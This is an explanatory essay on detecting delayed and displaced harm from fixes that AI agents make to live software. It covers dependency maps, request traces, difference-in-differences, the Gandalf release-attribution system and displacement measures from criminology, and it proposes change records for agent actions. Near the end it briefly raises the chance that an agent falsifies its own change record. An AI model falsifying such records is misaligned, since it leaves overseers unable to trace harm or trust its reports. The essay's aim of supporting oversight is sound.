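A tenfold increase in the stakes adds only about ten weeks to the main window, because under the exponential model few harms are still to appear by the end of it. Judging by the kernel data, real delays probably have a longer tail than the model assumes. It therefore makes sense to follow the main window with a few brief checks, for instance after six months and after the busiest day of the year, which take much less effort than continuous watching.

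If nobody can reverse a change, watching it for a long time after release is mostly wasted effort. For example, if an agent's fix permanently deletes old records, discovering a month later that someone needed them may save very little. The team should put its effort into the time before release, when it can test the change on a copy, keep a backup, or limit the fix to a small share of users. A backup also makes later watching worthwhile, provided the team keeps the backup for at least as long as it watches the fix.

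Before calculating how long to watch a fix, a team needs to know whether the fix will meet the conditions that could reveal its harm. For the retry setting, the important condition is a payment fault, which might not occur for six months. A team that makes the payment service fail in a test system can see the calls triple within minutes and add the cap the same day. The window after release then only has to cover the conditions the team couldn't reproduce.

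## How can harm in other systems be found and traced to the fix?

A team can test the retry setting against a payment fault only if it knows that the setting affects the payment service. With most fixes, the team first has to work out which other systems to watch. If one of them gets worse, the team has to determine whether the fix caused it, since services also get worse for unrelated reasons.

### Where to look

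The search should start with the systems that the changed system calls and those that call it. It should then cover systems that share a resource with it, such as a database or a limited number of connections. For example, refunds and subscriptions may have no direct link to checkout, but they can be disrupted if checkout overloads the payment service that all three use. The search should also include people who take over work, such as support staff who have to arrange refunds when customers pay twice. Their extra hours won't appear in any service's error rate.

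A *dependency map* records which systems rely on which others. It can include connections that are rarely in use, but somebody has to keep it up to date. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a Microsoft monitoring system, reports that the company's cloud was growing too fast to map accurately without a lot of work. A map can also list too many systems. If every service calls four others, up to 84 services lie within three steps of the changed one.

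A *request trace* follows a single request through each service that handles it, so it shows how people actually use the system. But traces cover only the period when they were recorded, and many companies keep only a sample. In the earlier discount-code example, the invoicing program runs on the first of the month, so two weeks of traces starting on the second would miss it. Even on the right day, if the program makes 200 calls and the company keeps one trace in 100, there is a 13% chance that the company keeps no trace of those calls. Traces also tend to miss competition for a shared machine, because no request passes between the competing services.

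The third source is a comparison of files, settings and records before and after the fix. It can reveal a change that the agent didn't mention. For the retry fix, it would show that one number in checkout's settings went from 1 to 3. It can't show who depends on the changed item, so a team also needs the map and traces to find who might be affected.

### A harm that no list would have included

In the early 1990s, cheap generic versions of diclofenac, a common painkiller for people, went on sale in India. By 1994 farmers were giving it to their cattle. The drug did not harm the cattle, but vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals developed kidney failure and died within weeks. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95% of them disappeared within a few years.

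Vultures had been disposing of the country's dead livestock, and could strip a cow in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers, and fed dogs and rats that spread rabies and other diseases. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) estimate that the loss of the vultures caused 104,386 additional human deaths a year, or roughly 500,000 over five years. Nash (2024) opened *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, a talk to reliability engineers, with the five-year figure.

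A careful vet listing the possible side effects in 1993 might have included harm to the cow, the farmer and people who drink the milk. The vet probably wouldn't have thought of vultures, let alone human deaths from rabies, which are several steps further removed. There was also no national count of vultures. The birds did essential work that nobody paid for or measured, like an old script that deletes temporary files unnoticed until somebody removes it and the disks fill up.

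People noticed the harm because someone was counting vultures for other reasons. In 1996, observers in a national park near Delhi found only half of the 353 nesting pairs recorded there in 1984. Suggested causes included a new disease and pesticides, and researchers didn't identify diclofenac as the cause until 2004. The government banned its use in animals two years later, but many farmers kept using it, and the vultures have not recovered.

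A team can also watch a few broad outcomes that matter whatever causes the harm, such as completed purchases, complaints, refunds and staff overtime, since a longer list of systems would not have solved this problem. Harm often shows up late in these outcomes, and they give little indication of its cause, so the team then needs a way to trace the harm back to the fix.

### Comparing with systems the fix did not reach

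Frank and Sudarshan couldn't simply compare deaths before and after 1994, because much else changed in India in those years. They used difference-in-differences, the method from the Cursor study in an earlier section:

**Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)**

Here A is the death rate in districts whose habitat suited the affected vultures, C is the rate in districts whose habitat suited them poorly, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Death rates rose by 4.7% in the districts with suitable habitat relative to the others.

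The method assumes that death rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount if the vultures had survived. This can't be proved, but the rates followed similar paths from 1988 to 1993. The result also held up when the economists took into account that the harm should be concentrated in districts with both vultures and a lot of livestock. EPIC's *The social costs of keystone species collapse*, a summary of the research, reports evidence for the steps between the vultures' decline and the deaths. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply, and water quality fell in the affected districts. An engineer can check intermediate steps in the same way. If retries caused a payment outage, the number of calls per purchase should have risen before the payment service's queue filled up.

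A team can release a fix in stages to compare servers with and without it. For example, it could apply the fix to ten of 100 servers, chosen at random, and leave the other 90 alone. A burst of traffic will affect both groups, so the team is unlikely to mistake it for an effect of the fix.

#### When the comparison group is affected too

This comparison is not valid if the fix also affects the untouched group, a problem known as *interference between units*. Suppose half of checkout's servers get the three-attempt setting. A fault then cuts the payment service's capacity to 750 calls a second while customers attempt 1,000 purchases a second. Assume the service completes 750 calls a second however many arrive, and every call has the same chance of success.

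| Servers with the retry setting | Failed purchases on those servers | Failed purchases on the others | Failed purchases overall | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% | 25% | 1,000 |
| Half | 7.6% | 42.4% | 25% | About 1,300 |
| All | 25% | – | 25% | About 2,030 |

In the middle row, the setting prevents no failures, although it seems to prevent about 35 per 100 purchases. The servers that retry take a larger share of the scarce capacity, and customers on the other servers lose exactly as much as customers on the retrying servers gain. After the full release, the advantage disappears and the payment service has to handle twice as many calls. A real service would probably do worse, because overload often reduces the number of calls it can complete.

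A partial release can also be too small to cause the harm. In the earlier fault, half of all payment calls fail and the service can process 1,500 calls a second. The load is 1,750 calls a second with the setting on every server, but only 1,375 with it on half of them. The load stays within capacity until about two-thirds of the servers have the setting, so every stage of the release up to that point would go well.

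Teams usually deal with interference by comparing larger units that share as little as possible. If each region has its own payment service, the team can change all of checkout's servers in some regions and none in others. The sample is smaller, though, because a company may have hundreds of servers but only six regions, and regions also differ from each other.

Comparison groups are rarely completely isolated from the fix. Only two of the districts in Frank and Sudarshan's data lay entirely outside the range of the affected vultures, so the comparison districts probably suffered some of the harm too. The economists therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound. If errors rise from 50 to 80 in a region with the fix and from 50 to 60 in a region without it, the estimated harm is 20 errors. But if the fix also caused 5 of the 10 extra errors in the second region, the true harm in the first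 region is 25. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers*, sets out conditions under which an analyst can remove this bias and estimate the spillover itself.

### Ruling out coincidence

Often there is no clean comparison group, and several things have changed at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark with about 60 overlapping faults, between 39% and 76% of alerts fitted more than one active fault, depending on the application. The faults overlap more than they normally would by design, but a busy company with many agents could face a milder version of this problem.

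A quick way to test whether a fix caused harm in another system is to look at an outcome that the fix could not have affected. That outcome must be exposed to the same outside disturbances as the suspect one. If payment errors rise after the retry change, for example, the team can look at errors in an internal holiday-booking tool that shares the same network but never calls checkout or the payment service. If those errors rise at the same moment, a network fault is the more likely explanation. If they stay flat, a network fault is less likely, though a second change to the payment service could still be the cause.

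Watching many metrics also produces false alarms. Suppose a team checks 200 metrics after a harmless fix and treats a change as real if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. The team should expect ten false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, which lowers it to 0.025% for each one. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%.

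But a stricter threshold also misses more real harm. Take a harm that is three times as large as the typical random error in its metric:

| Metrics watched | Threshold for each | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.025% | 25% |

This is a good reason to choose, before the release, about ten metrics that the fix is likely to harm and test those first. The team can still look through the other 190 metrics, but should treat a surprising change there only as a lead. It can then test the lead on fresh data, for example by switching the fix off in one region to see whether the metric recovers.

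### Linking failures to releases at Microsoft

Gandalf, the system that Li and colleagues describe, automatically traced failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud to software releases. It predates the use of AI agents to repair live services, so the releases it tracked were ordinary ones. Azure was making more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several in one day. Looking only at which releases came before a failure would often leave several possible causes.

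Gandalf first groups similar error messages into fault types. Every hour it forecasts how often each type should occur, based on the past 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. Azure's logs contained over 2,000 fault types. If random variation followed a normal distribution, checking 2,000 types every hour would produce about three false flags a day, so a flag alone doesn't count as evidence against a release.

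The next step is to find a suspect. Each fault counts as a vote against every release that reached the same machine shortly before it, and as a veto in favour of any release that arrived shortly after it, since a release can't cause a fault that came first. The score for a release is

**S = Σᵢ wᵢ log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1)]**

Pᵢ is the number of votes in time window i, and B is the number of vetoes within 72 hours. The windows cover the first hour, the first day, the first three days and the whole time since the release, with weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A window counts only if it has more votes than vetoes. A release gets no score if a fault type was equally common before and after it.

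Gandalf also checks where the faults occur, and rules out a release if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault recently received it. For example, if 100 machines have a fault and only 60 of them recently received release Y, Gandalf rules out Y. Adding this check raised precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 77%. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the release.

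Gandalf's fast version looks at the hour before and the hour after each release and decides within about five minutes. Its slower version covers 30 days. In one case, machines began to crash 24 to 72 hours after an update to networking software, and Gandalf identified that update among the many others under way at the time.

#### How accurate was it?

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in releases to the machines that run customers' programs. Li and colleagues report a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 100%, meaning that no bad release of this kind caused a serious outage. For the services that manage those machines, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall.

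Gandalf raised 39 alarms about these services, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of about 95% by the usual definition and still a good result. The 99.8% appears to be the share of all the roughly 1,200 releases in which it didn't miss anything. All of these figures can count only the bad releases that somebody eventually identified, so a harm that nobody ever connected with a release would not appear as a miss.

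The system also relied on engineers' knowledge. Teams could tell it which fault types mattered most. When the researchers removed these adjustments for new fault types, recall fell by 73%.

Slow and displaced harm remained difficult to trace. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. A later update to a customer's operating system failed when it tried to access the missing folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. Gandalf also lowers the score of older releases, because new faults usually come from new changes. Precision fell by 59% without this rule, but the rule makes it harder to find a defect like the one in Microsoft's July 2026 gateway update, which stayed hidden for more than three months. By the time that defect surfaced, the update was running worldwide, so no group without it was left for comparison.

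The voting rule is also limited in tracing displaced harm because it links a fault only to releases on the same machine. By itself, it would not connect an overloaded payment service with a new setting on checkout's servers. Gandalf can also trace a fault only to changes it receives a record of. If an agent edits a setting directly and nothing logs the edit as a change, the search will identify another change or none.

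More recent tools start from the agent's actions. ReplayRCA can show by replay that a particular action affected the outcome, but no team can restore a live service with real customers to the exact earlier state that a replay needs.

### How much of the gain moved elsewhere?

Once a team has evidence that a fix harmed a neighbour, it will want to know whether the fix was still worthwhile. Criminologists face the same question when police concentrate on one area and crime rises in the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure for this called the *weighted displacement quotient*. In the form that Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give, it is

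**WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)**

For software, A can be the number of errors in the fixed system, B the number in its neighbour, and C the number in a comparison system that the fix doesn't reach. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| System | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed system (A) | 100 | 40 |
| Neighbour (B) | 50 | 80 |
| Comparison (C) | 500 | 500 |

The numerator is 80/500 − 50/500 = 0.06, and the denominator is 40/500 − 100/500 = −0.12. The quotient is −0.5, so half of the gain was displaced. The fix removed 60 errors from one system, but 30 appeared in a neighboring system, for a net reduction of 30.

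A quotient of −1 means that the neighbour's losses cancelled the gain, and a quotient below −1 means that the fix did more harm than good. A positive quotient means that the neighbour improved too, which criminologists call a *diffusion of benefits*. The measure makes sense only if the fixed system improved. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* explains that if crime didn't fall in the target area, there is nothing to displace. A fix that doesn't improve its own system can still damage a neighbour, but that harm hasn't been displaced and needs a different calculation.

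The comparison system can change the answer a lot. If its errors had risen by 20%, from 500 to 600, that general rise would explain 10 of the neighbour's 30 extra errors, and the fixed system would have had 120 errors without the fix. The quotient would then be −0.25 and the net reduction 60.

Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. If errors occur independently, a rise from 50 to 80 is consistent with a true increase of about 8 to 52. Even if the gain of 60 is exact, the displaced share could be anything from 13% to 87%. Real errors tend to come in bursts, which widens the range.

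The choice of neighbours matters for a similar reason. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing a uniform ring around the target area, because rivers, parks and busy roads can stop offenders from moving into parts of the ring. In software, a team that counted every service in the data centre as a neighbour might see errors rise from 5,000 to 5,030 and be unable to tell the 30 displaced errors from ordinary variation.

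The quotient also gives every error the same weight. If an error in the fixed system means a page loads slowly and an error in the neighbouring system means a double charge, 30 new errors may easily do more harm than the 60 that went away.

#### Evidence from policing

Displacement does not always happen. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020), in *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, reached the same conclusion about programmes that try to remove the causes of crime in particular places.

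Exceptions include a Philadelphia experiment with foot patrols, in which violent street crime fell by 23% in the target areas and some of it moved nearby, though there was still a net reduction. In Camden, New Jersey, Ratcliffe and Breen's study of extra patrols suggested that the benefits spread for violent crime, burglary and drug crime, but that vehicle crime was displaced. A single fix can likewise help one neighbouring system and harm another, so it is better to calculate a separate quotient for each type of harm.

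The largest experiment in the review, on 1,919 streets in Bogotá, had less encouraging results. Some of the streets got twice as much police patrol time, better city services or both. *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) found modest and uncertain improvements on those streets and signs that crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. It ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, but also found suggestive evidence that murders and rapes fell by 5% across the city.

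These results don't provide a displacement rate for software. Load is probably more likely to move than crime, because a burglar who finds police on one street may give up for the night, while a request that one server turns away usually goes to another. But fixes can also benefit neighboring systems. Repairing a memory leak, for instance, frees memory for every program on the same machine.

### Who can see the harm, and what should the agent record?

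The team that makes a fix usually watches its own metrics, while the team that suffers from it sees a problem with no obvious cause. Even good evidence may not convince the first team that its fix is responsible. When Gandalf stopped an update to an Azure service because of failures in a different service, the update's team said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. This time the team investigated and found that its update was at fault. A fix was already in place by the time customers reported problems.

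An agent with access to neighbouring teams' data should check their error rates both before and after the fix. Those teams also need to be able to search other teams' changes and, preferably, pause one that seems to be hurting them. Otherwise the decision to revisit the fix rests with the team whose alert has just cleared, which has the least reason to do so.

Tracing harm back to a fix requires a good record of the change. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) proposes a list of what agents that manage networks should record, including the goal the agent accepted, the plan it chose, the observations it relied on and how fresh they were, the model version, who or what authorised the action, confirmation that the action took effect, and a link to the way to undo it. The paper presents a design and reports no test results. It also leaves deliberate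 falsification out of scope, so it would be sensible for the tool that applies the change, rather than the agent, to write as much of the record as possible.

Their list serves mainly recovery and audit. To trace displaced harm, the record also needs to name the systems that the change might affect. For the retry setting, it could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Change and time | Checkout's attempts per payment call raised from 1 to 3 on March 3 at 14:05 UTC |
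| Reason | Alert for 5% failed purchases, last read at 14:02 |
| Agent and authority | Model version, and the rule or person that allowed the change |
| Systems it might affect | Payment service, and everything else that calls it |
| Not checked | Payment service's spare capacity; whether it recognises repeated requests |
| Confirmation | New setting active on all servers at 14:09 |
| How to undo it | Restore the previous value, 1 |

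Suppose the payment service collapses in September. An engineer who searches for recent changes to that service will find nothing, because the agent edited checkout's settings, and did so six months earlier. Searching for changes that might *affect* the payment service will turn up this record, along with the warning that nobody checked the capacity.

Each payment call can also include its attempt number and the identifier of the setting that produced it. The payment team can then see during the fault that about 43% of its calls are second or third attempts, and which change allowed them. Erman and colleagues also recommend an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when a system repeats a request, which would let the payment service avoid the double charges.

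Organisations often delete detailed logs after a few weeks to save money. But a change record like the one above takes up less space than a short email, so a company can afford to keep it for as long as the change remains in place.
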